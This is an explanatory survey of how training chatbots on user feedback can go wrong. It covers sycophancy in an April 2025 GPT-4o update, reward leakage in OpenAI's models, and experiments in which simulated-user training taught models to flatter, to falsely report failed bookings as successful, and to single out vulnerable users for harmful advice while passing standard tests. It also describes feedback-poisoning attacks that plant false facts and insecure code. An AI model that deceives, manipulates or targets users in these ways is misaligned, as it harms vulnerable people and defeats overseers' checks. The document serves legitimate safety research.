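AdLlama, based on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, was trained using PPO with penalties for KL divergence and length. For ten weeks in early 2024, 34,849 American advertisers received either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate example advertisements. The click rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% of views compared with 3.1%. The standard error implies a range of roughly 1–13% for this increase, so the benefit is fairly well established but its size is uncertain.

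Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their texts. The researchers took this as a sign that advertisers liked its suggestions. The extra versions may also explain part of the rise in clicks, because they gave Meta's delivery system more to choose from, and it favours whichever version performs best.

Clicks stood in for purchases, which were too rare to give a clear signal. Purchases are easier to measure on a shopping site. *AIGQ* (2026) tested a system that suggests searches on the home page of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and learns from clicks. Over 30 days, the system raised orders by 10.3% and the share of users who returned within a week by 3.7%. That test compared whole systems. In a separate ten-day test that varied only the training schedule, updating the model daily with new click data raised the click rate, which supports Cursor's view that recent feedback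 is worth the effort of collecting.

### How soon the outcome is known

The three kinds of product differ in how quickly the company learns whether an answer was good, and in whether the person giving feedback can judge the answer's quality.

| Product | Early signal | When the real outcome appears | Can the person judge at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship chat | Heart or reply, within minutes | Weeks or months | Enjoyment, yes; effect on their life, poorly |
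| Advice or factual answers | Heart or thumbs-up, within minutes | When the user acts on the answer, if ever | Often not |
| Code suggestions | Acceptance, within seconds | When the code runs, or much later for hidden faults | Usually |
| Coding agents | Edits kept or complaints, often within an hour | Code review and later maintenance | Partly |
| Advertising | Click, within seconds | Purchase and use of the product | Interest, yes; the product, not yet |

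Code has the best feedback of the three because a programmer can run it, and error messages don't depend on how the user feels. But some problems appear later and affect other people. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents raised productivity, but reviewers then took longer, made more comments, and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. The study wasn't randomised, and it doesn't isolate the effect of training on user feedback. It does show that an acceptance signal can miss extra work for reviewers, since the programmer who accepts an edit may not be the one who reviews it.

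Cursor expects this problem to change as agents take on longer tasks. Users will respond less often, but they will be judging finished work, which should make each response more informative. Finished work is also larger and takes longer to check, so users may approve more of it unread.

Feedback is weakest for chat products. A user can say at once whether a reply was kind or funny, but a tenant who asks about a deposit may not learn for months whether the legal advice was right, and the company will probably never find out. Advertisers can compare clicks with sales, but no similar record exists for whether a conversation left someone better informed.

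### What short tests miss

An A/B test of a single default setting could show no change on average if the setting pleased some users and annoyed others. Steenhoek and Abdullaev (2026) report in *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness* that some developers wanted fewer suggestions and others wanted Copilot to do more. Microsoft responded by letting people choose how readily Copilot makes suggestions.

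Even a very large test can miss rare harms. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one message out of 100,000, and a new version doubles that rate. With a million messages in each group, the company would expect 10 cases from the old version and 20 from the new one, a difference that could be due to chance. It would also have to find all 30 cases, and users may not have reported them because they liked the answers.

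Slow effects are even harder to measure. If a chatbot gradually makes people more dependent on it or more confident in their mistakes, a seven-day test ends before much has happened. A longer test may not help if it measures only approval or use, because both can rise as the harm grows. Carroll and colleagues predicted this when they showed that a system can earn more reward by changing the person who gives it. OpenAI's A/B tests also looked favourable before it released the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. Other products have the same problem. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) reports a test on nearly two million visitors to Taobao's shopping livestreams. The new system led people to view more product pages, but the paper draws no conclusion about long-term effects.

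Frequent releases can also hide a gradual decline, because each test normally compares a new version with the one before it. If every release made some unmeasured quality 0.1% worse, no single comparison would reveal it, but at one release every five hours the quality would fall by about a third in 12 weeks. A company could guard against this by keeping a small random group of users on an old version for several months and comparing them with everyone else, using measures that are not part of the reward.

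## The GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. The update had done well in A/B tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI first published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, then a longer one on 2 May.

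### From release to rollback

OpenAI usually tests many small post-training changes separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates it. According to OpenAI, the April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT stores about a user between conversations) and fresher data.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentioned "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Complaints began right away. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that when a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI also described more worrying behaviour, such as validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging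 them to act on impulse.

By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Changing the prompt is quick but affects a model's answers less than post-training does. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back first (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025).

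### How a new reward could have caused it

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards, each with its own weight. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but says user feedback can also favour agreeable answers. It believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It has not said what the primary reward measures or published any of the weights.

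As a hypothetical example, suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary reward and 3 points higher on the thumbs reward. If the thumbs reward has 10% of the total weight, the flattering answer's combined reward is 0.6 points lower than the honest one's. At 30%, it is 0.2 points higher. At the RLHF optimum with β = 0.1, training would cut the odds of flattery by a factor of about 400 with the 10% weight and raise them by a factor of about 7 with the 30% weight.

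By the same arithmetic, testing each change separately could miss the problem. If two changes each moved the gap by 0.4 points towards flattery, the honest answer would still score higher after either change alone, but lower after both.

### How well the evidence supports this explanation

OpenAI observed that the new model was more sycophantic and that its own tests had not detected this, but it inferred the cause. It called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part". It reported no ablation, an experiment in which developers retrain a model without one of the changes to see whether the problem disappears. Training a model with each of the eight possible combinations of the three main changes would separate the effect of each change from the effects of combining them.

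OpenAI was similarly cautious about memory. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Researchers have since tested the effect of memory in experiments on personalised models.

The two accounts also leave unclear how much OpenAI's use of thumbs ratings had changed. In the first, OpenAI mentioned the ratings as a normal part of training and blamed the update's problems on too much attention to short-term feedback. In the second, it described the reward based on thumbs ratings as an addition. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, but it did not explain the difference.

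Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, make the firmer claim that OpenAI's teams examined the update and traced the problem to too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. Their account adds little independent evidence, since those teams were presumably the source of OpenAI's own diagnosis and the article describes no experiment.

The article also reports that the late-March version OpenAI restored was itself sycophantic, which a reward introduced in late April cannot explain. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. The newsletter Interconnects suggests more generally that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer, as happens with every thumbs rating. This matches the conjecture of Shapira and colleagues.

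OpenAI's account is most reliable about its own decisions. Only the company knew that its tests had looked good and that it had released the model despite testers' doubts, and it had little to gain from admitting either. Its explanation of the cause is less reliable, because it had a reason to prefer one that blamed something it had already removed. A single incident also cannot show how often rewards based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings lead to sycophancy. Meta's experiment with heart reactions is better evidence that this kind of reward changes a model, but not that it makes the model agree with users' mistakes.

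### Why the review let it through

Before a release, OpenAI ran four kinds of check:

- **Offline evaluations** tested mathematics, coding, chat and personality on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good.
- **Safety evaluations** could block a launch, but mostly covered harm by malicious users. They also included some high-stakes questions, for example about suicide or health.
- **Spot checks**, which staff called "vibe checks", relied on experienced employees talking to the model. Some said that it felt slightly off.
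- **Small A/B tests** measured thumbs ratings, preferences between paired answers and patterns of use. Users seemed to like the model.

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had instructed its models to avoid it in the Model Spec, its public description of how they should behave. The company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made this research part of its release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

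The A/B test was also a poor check on the new reward, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn the thumbs ratings that the test counted.

It is less clear why the public reacted so differently from the users in the test. People may enjoy compliments at first but get annoyed when they are repeated. Or most users may have continued to like the model while a vocal minority complained. OpenAI has not published figures that would distinguish between these explanations.

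Employees told the newspaper that, of a handful of candidates in the A/B test, one known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. They said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. According to three employees, the team set up a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account, saying that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. In both accounts, OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it later called wrong.

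### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised many changes in its two accounts. Later documents that help to show which ones it carried out include its release notes up to August 2026, *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* and *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) is the source for the personality settings.

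| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | OpenAI published sycophancy scores for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Evaluate other behavioural problems | It added a test set for emotional reliance in October 2025 |
| Let behavioural problems block a launch | It has announced no blocked launch in the release notes, though it might not announce one |
| Sometimes offer an opt-in "alpha" test | The release notes mention none |
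| Explain updates and their known limitations | It listed limitations for two updates in June 2025, but not for several changes of tone in 2026 |
| Offer several default personalities | It added five in November 2025 to an existing set |
| Seek broader public input | It used public input when it revised the Model Spec in September 2025 |
| Give long-term satisfaction more weight | It said in August 2025 that it had "changed how we use feedback", but not how |

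The clearest change was in GPT-5's training, where OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of prompts, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The drop measured in live traffic is more convincing than the offline score, which may partly reflect reward hacking. But OpenAI does not describe the scorer in enough detail for outsiders to judge either result.

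User feedback still influences ChatGPT. OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router that chooses which model answers each request, and it trains the router on signals that include users' preferences and how often they switch models. The company also credits user feedback for changes in the tone of later models. It has not said whether it still uses thumbs ratings as a reward for the answers themselves.

OpenAI still tracks how often people come back, one of the measures on which HH did well. It says that it cares less about time spent than about whether people did what they came to do, but that it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end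 of the year.

### The goblin habit

One of the promised remedies, letting users select a personality, led to another unintended habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The main source was the training for one of the personalities, "Nerdy". It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest.

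The Nerdy instructions asked for playful language, which could account for some of this, so OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers containing those words. During training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only to those written with them. OpenAI suspects the habit spread partly because later supervised fine-tuning used some of the model's own answers as examples.

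More published evidence supports this diagnosis than the one for sycophancy, although OpenAI again did not report retraining the model with only the suspect reward removed. OpenAI designed the reward itself rather than deriving it from users' ratings, so the case is not evidence of what users approve of. It shows that a reward meant for one setting can change a model's behaviour in others. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and picked up the habit too.

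In March 2026, according to its release notes, OpenAI reduced another habit in GPT-5.3 Instant, "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". A reward for continued conversation could produce such phrases, but OpenAI has not said what caused them.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Many people were attached to GPT-4o despite its flattery, or perhaps partly because of it. When GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their feelings in public, so these percentages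 do not describe ChatGPT's users in general.

The dispute continued as OpenAI changed how people could use the model. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Users were angry partly because, from September 2025, ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model they had chosen.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). With hundreds of millions of daily users, that could still be several hundred thousand people, and most users could not choose it because they did not pay. Four days later, OpenAI also removed the version that outside developers had used to follow ChatGPT's updates. Wu notes that the newest fixed copy still available to developers dates from November 2024, so outside researchers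 cannot easily test the 2025 versions.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. Carroll and colleagues predicted this kind of influence, but the protests don't establish that it happened. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o, and others objected mainly to losing the choice.

### Claims of harm

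Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Such cases can show that harm may occur, but not how often the chatbot caused it. Researchers have since measured some effects of sycophancy in trials.

By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, and more followed. In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued the company, mainly for allegedly making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states cite the sycophancy of some of OpenAI's models as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. Florida had sued in June, and a California court proceeding combines many of the private cases. Later in October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy also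 sued. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop her seizure medication and told her to hide it from her doctors before she died (IBTimes UK, 2026, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*).

These are allegations, not court findings. They also concern much more than the April update. That update was live for less than a week, whereas people used other versions of GPT-4o for nearly two years. Even if the plaintiffs prove that GPT-4o's agreeableness harmed someone, that would not prove that training on thumbs ratings made it agreeable.

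## Experiments with simulated users

Some researchers use language models to play the users when they test whether training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings makes a chatbot dangerous. Testing this with real people, for example by training a chatbot on ratings from people with addictions and seeing what it tells them, would be slow, expensive and unethical. Simulation also lets researchers set the share of vulnerable users, which a company with a live product can't control and usually doesn't know.

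Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated users to study how a model behaves when it is trained to get a thumbs-up. The model learned to encourage drug use, lie about bookings and single out the users most likely to reward such behaviour.

### Repeated training on simulated thumbs

A language model first wrote about 128,000 opening situations, enough that no training run used the same one twice. Training then went in rounds:

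1. The model in training answers a large batch of simulated users. In the main experiments it starts as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training.
2. Another language model takes the user's point of view and rates each answer from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest go unused.
4. KTO trains the model on these examples, and the updated model begins the next round.

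Llama-3-8B-Instruct also produced the ratings, except in the setting about risky acts, where the researchers found it unrealistic and used GPT-4o-mini instead. They derived the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from ratings because language models were very bad at giving feedback only occasionally, as real users do. Training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

| Setting | The user's situation | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
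|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as gamble, steal or take drugs | Approval | To encourage the plan, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking tool always fails | No mention of an error | To claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice on risky acts | Is unsure whether to try something such as smoking or skipping medication | The user trying it, because those who did always enjoyed it | To leave out the risks and encourage the user |
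| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political leaning | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Before training, Llama behaved well in almost every case, though it gave some poor advice on risky acts and often agreed with users' political views. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, then grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction considers selling medication from her workplace, and the trained model calls the plan clever. KTO can only reinforce answers that the model writes, so small differences between early answers must have been enough to start the change.

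### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

In these first experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour. That is plausible for booking, where users cannot see the failed attempt, but many people in therapy would prefer honest help. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users gave high ratings when the model approved of their harmful plans, and the others did so when it advised against them.

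When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them, while treating the other 98% appropriately. The researchers add in a blog post of the same title that vulnerable users received almost as much harmful advice in this case as when they made up a larger share of users.

The model identified vulnerable users from a profile in its prompt, which imitated a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. The profiles described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and other users as independent. In one example, a model from the 2% condition received the same message from two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. The two versions differed only in their character traits. The model praised the independent Mateo for facing the problem and offered to explore its causes. It told the dependent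 Mateo to assert his dominance and said that his wife should be more submissive.

A simple example shows why training favours approving only of vulnerable users' plans. Suppose vulnerable users rate approval 9 and honest advice 4, while everyone else rates approval 2 and honest advice 8. If 2% of users are vulnerable, giving everyone honest advice gives an average rating of 7.92, and giving everyone approval gives 2.14. Targeting approval at vulnerable users gives the highest average, 8.02, but this is only 0.1 above honest advice for everyone, so a company that watched average ratings would hardly notice the targeting.

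The blog post argues that the number of vulnerable users matters more than their share. A model can learn about Paris even if much less than 5% of its training text is about the city, and it may likewise need only enough examples of vulnerable users to recognise them. This would make a large product riskier than a small one with the same mix of users. Selecting the most extreme conversations can also magnify a small group's influence. If a company ranks all conversations together and keeps the top sixteenth as good examples, users who account for 2% of conversations can supply up to 32% of those examples.

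In further tests, with half the users vulnerable, the researchers replaced the descriptions of gullibility with other cues. When vulnerable users' profiles mentioned red things and other users' mentioned blue ones, the model learned to target vulnerable users even faster than before. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the original model more careful. When there were no profiles and the opening messages differed only subtly, the model struggled to tell users apart after one message but could do so after two. When the opening messages were identical, so that only the user's next reply could help the model tell them apart, 75% of conversations with vulnerable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

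These cues might work less well when only 2% of users are vulnerable. With the ratings in the example, approval gets a higher expected rating only if the chance that the user is vulnerable exceeds about 55%. A weak cue can raise the chance above that level when half the users are vulnerable, but at 2% the cue has to be very informative.

### Harmful advice with kind reasons

The researchers also had a model write out its reasoning before it answered. They had trained this model with 10% vulnerable users, but never on written reasoning. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, a dependent user's profile included the claim that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill him. The model recommended the drug in 19 of 20 answers, mostly by insisting that the doctors were wrong.

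Written reasoning doesn't necessarily reveal how a model arrives at an answer, and the prompt pushed this model unusually hard to examine its motives. Still, the result suggests that companies checking a model's reasoning for manipulation could miss it if they search for hostile intentions, because the reasoning may show only apparent concern for the user.

### Why two safeguards fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried adding safety data to every round of training. They took comparisons from Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant dataset and a Peking University safety dataset, and split them into good and bad examples. In some settings harm fell, but only slightly, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. A likely reason is that the two kinds of data hardly conflict. A model can refuse to help a stranger rob a bank and still approve of a dependent user's gambling,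 because the prompts look so different.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini judge each conversation and removed harmful ones before training. For the judging, they tried a general question about harm, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cutoff. In another version, they used the rejected answers as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and filtering failed in two ways.

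In therapy talk and politics, the model learned to give harmful answers even though the judge caught most of them. According to the blog post, the model extrapolated from milder answers that had passed the filter. For example, the judge might accept both "Please don't buy more tickets" and "I can see why you want to". If users consistently prefer the second, training rewards indulgence, and the model can become more indulgent than any answer it was trained on. Even after removing every harmful example, the developer would therefore have to make sure that training does not consistently favor the slightly worse of the acceptable answers.

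By the end of training, the judge was rejecting nearly all the therapy conversations. A company would notice that, but if only 2% of its users received harmful answers, the rejection rate could be low enough to overlook. The judge would have been more useful in these two settings for checking answers before users saw them, since it could recognise most of the harmful ones.

In booking and advice on risky acts, the judge missed much of the bad behaviour, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the booking tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. With the filter, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but began to talk users out of booking. When one user asked for a film festival pass, the model hid the error and suggested that watching so many subtitled films might be tiring. Users discover a false booking when they arrive without a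 ticket, but those who were talked out of booking may never suspect anything. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains after each form of manipulation is removed.

### What standard tests missed

The researchers gave the trained models two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. One sycophancy test measures how much a user's suggestion changes the model's answers to quiz questions, and the other measures how much a user's opinion of a text changes the model's feedback on it. The toxicity score is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a sentence is toxic. Higher scores are worse.

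| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users vulnerable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% vulnerable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on risky acts | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

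The model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original. The model trained with safety data beat the original on all three tests and had the best score on two. It still gave harmful advice in therapy conversations, so the safeguard improved the test results much more than the behaviour. Williams and colleagues compare targeting to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular cue, except that nobody planted it. The test prompts don't contain the cue, so they don't trigger the behaviour.

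A company could repeat such tests with real users' profiles or stored memories in the prompt. In a reply under the blog post, the researchers say this would be affordable and would probably detect some, but not all, of the harmful behaviour.

### How realistic the simulation is

An eight-billion-parameter model from 2024 is weak by today's standards. The researchers saw similar harm with three versions of Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and they expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. The incentive to manipulate users does not depend on the model's size, but the outcome might. A stronger model may be better at spotting vulnerable users, but its safety training may also be harder to undo.

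The reward is a more serious difference from real products. In the main experiments the model learned only from users' ratings, whereas Meta gave hearts a weight of at most 0.3 alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Williams and colleagues came closest to this when they mixed in safety data, but that isn't the same as scoring every answer for safety. Their results show what user feedback can do when little else in training counteracts it. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update suggests that other rewards can fail to counteract it, because a new reward in that update weakened the one that had limited sycophancy.

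The prompts also produced much of the result. The researchers instructed the model that played vulnerable users to want approval, so the study can't show that real people reward approval. In the booking setting, they told the chatbot that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one. They acknowledge that the failing tool and the always enjoyable risks are unrealistic too. Cursor's objection that people are harder to simulate than computers applies here.

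Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. Since 2% of users were enough, the result matters if even a small minority gives this kind of feedback. They list several reasons to expect that some users will: people like validation, rate answers before the consequences appear, and can't see everything a chatbot does, and a few want it to misbehave. Logs provide some evidence for this, as Liu and colleagues found users praising models for going along with improper requests. Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on apps known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai's. This suggests, but doesn't show, that the optimisation was responsible.

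The evidence cited from real people is a study by Wen and colleagues, in which human judges accepted more wrong answers after RLHF. Later criticism of that study's training setup weakens this evidence.

The experiments also provide little evidence about whether a model will change what people want, as theory predicts. The therapy users had fixed wishes, and the model learned to satisfy them. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, which would give the model more time to influence users, but training became unstable and harm did not clearly increase.

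### When the model can't tell who wants approval

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to be empathetic. A newer and larger model played the users, whose wants were hidden. The reward was the simulated user's emotional state at the end of the conversation. In the existing set of user profiles, 24.6% of users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied this share from zero to 50%.

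They tested the trained models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged half of the posters to be at fault. The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they had done nothing wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this share almost unchanged, but each additional ten percentage points of validation-seekers raised it by about three or four points, depending on which language model judged the replies.

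Training made the model more lenient with everyone, not only with the people who wanted leniency. Across the runs with at least 24.6% validation-seekers, false reassurance rose by 11.1 points for at-fault posters who asked to be told if they were wrong, almost as much as the 12.7-point rise for those who made no special request.

To check whether the model had lost the ability to recognise fault, Zhang and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of blameless posters whom the model reassures and F the share of at-fault posters. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

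discrimination d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the model separates the groups better, and a lower c means that it reassures people more readily. The original model had H = 61% and F = 34%, so d′ was about 0.69 and c about 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ by 0.12. Those changes imply that the model would separate the groups slightly better but reassure more people in both, about 79% of blameless posters and 49% of at-fault ones.

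The earlier arithmetic helps to explain this. A model that can't identify users has to choose one policy for all of them. If other users strongly dislike approval, giving it to everyone increases average reward only when most users want it. But if approval lowers the reward from other users by only half a point, giving it to everyone increases average reward once about 9% of users want it. In this experiment, the model also rarely wrote challenging answers during training, so other users had few chances to reward them.

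When the researchers stated each user's wish during training, the model instead mostly targeted its reassurance at users who wanted it. It reassured at least 96% of posters who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with others. Williams and colleagues also found targeting, even when the cue was as arbitrary as a user's favourite colour. In this study, the one run that gave each type of user a meaningless tag did not lead to targeting, but it behaved unusually in other ways, so it doesn't settle whether arbitrary cues are enough.

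Replacing the user's emotion with another model's rating of the whole conversation reduced the effect by only about a quarter or less. Standard sycophancy tests again missed most of the change. Five of six usable empathetic models released by other developers also reassured posters who were at fault more than their starting models did, even when the posters asked for honesty. However, those models differed from their starting models in many ways.

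Two people checked 150 of the replies and largely agreed with the automatic judges, which makes the measurements more trustworthy. But none of the feedback came from people, so this experiment, too, can't show how many real users want validation or how strongly they reward it.

### Deliberate poisoning of feedback

Some users may give misleading feedback on purpose. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone with an ordinary account could change what a model tells everyone, using only requests and ratings. They simulated the feedback and trained open models with about seven billion parameters, so they did not alter any company's product.

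When 200 of 2,000 examples were malicious, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal on as many as 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to about 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a company that relied on such tests would not notice the attack.

The effect was weaker when the model had to write its own answer. At ordinary levels of poisoning, the invented facts and false news had almost no influence, and even 5,000 malicious examples among 10,000 produced false answers only 16% of the time in a preliminary test. The model picked up insecure programming habits more easily, and they appeared in 60% of its solutions to the relevant coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to overwrite its knowledge. Most of their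 experiments used KTO. With DPO, the effect in multiple-choice tests was only 11%.

For false news, the effect of malicious feedback depended much more on the number of malicious examples than on their share of the data. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time. The malicious ratings all pushed in the same direction, and the ordinary ones did little to cancel them because most concerned other subjects.

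Hillel and colleagues call for audits of feedback, better data cleaning and training methods that resist manipulation, but did not test any of these. They also informed major AI companies of their findings. The BlenderBot researchers had some success with discarding feedback from users whose ratings looked unreliable, although a careful attacker could avoid detection by rating most answers honestly. A company could also limit how many training examples come from one account, which would reduce a single user's influence unless that user had many accounts.

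## Surveys and trials with users

Researchers set the preferences of simulated users, so only studies of real people can show how much people differ in what they want and whether the answers they approve of are good for them.

### How the sample changes the winner

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, including British and American samples that roughly matched the census. They asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and then continued with the highest-rated model. The study collected 8,011 conversations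 and 68,371 rated answers.

The models' ranking depended on who rated them and what those people talked about. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Zephyr-7B, another small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Some of these differences are probably noise, since the top ten models were hard to tell apart using random samples of 100 people. Refusals lowered scores, as did phrases like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", but refusals and formatting together explained only about 6% of the variation in scores.

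The researchers then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Models chosen by 100 American men tended to suit Americans as a whole less well than those chosen by 100 people from the full American sample. When 100 white Americans chose, the model suited the population slightly better on average than a representative group's choice, but left non-white participants worse off. Theorists had warned that pooling preferences could have this effect.

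Even the Americans' favourite model got the top rating in only 45% of the opening turns in which it appeared, compared with 25% if people had picked one of four answers at random. Ghafouri and colleagues found that PRISM participants sometimes gave very different scores to nearly identical answers, so not all of the other 55% reflect settled differences in taste.

### When the answers are too alike

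Recruiting varied annotators helps only if they have varied answers to choose from. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model writes four secular answers, both groups have to pick one of them, and the developer doesn't learn that their preferences differ.

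The Bradley-Terry formula shows why more annotators can't solve this. Suppose annotator i scores an answer as q + wᵢ · v, where q is its general quality, v is 1 if it mentions faith and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is how much this annotator wants it to. Then

P(annotator i prefers A to B) = σ(q_A − q_B + wᵢ · (v_A − v_B))

When neither answer mentions faith, v_A − v_B is zero, so wᵢ has no effect on the annotator's choice. The company therefore can't learn about wᵢ from these comparisons, however many people it recruits.

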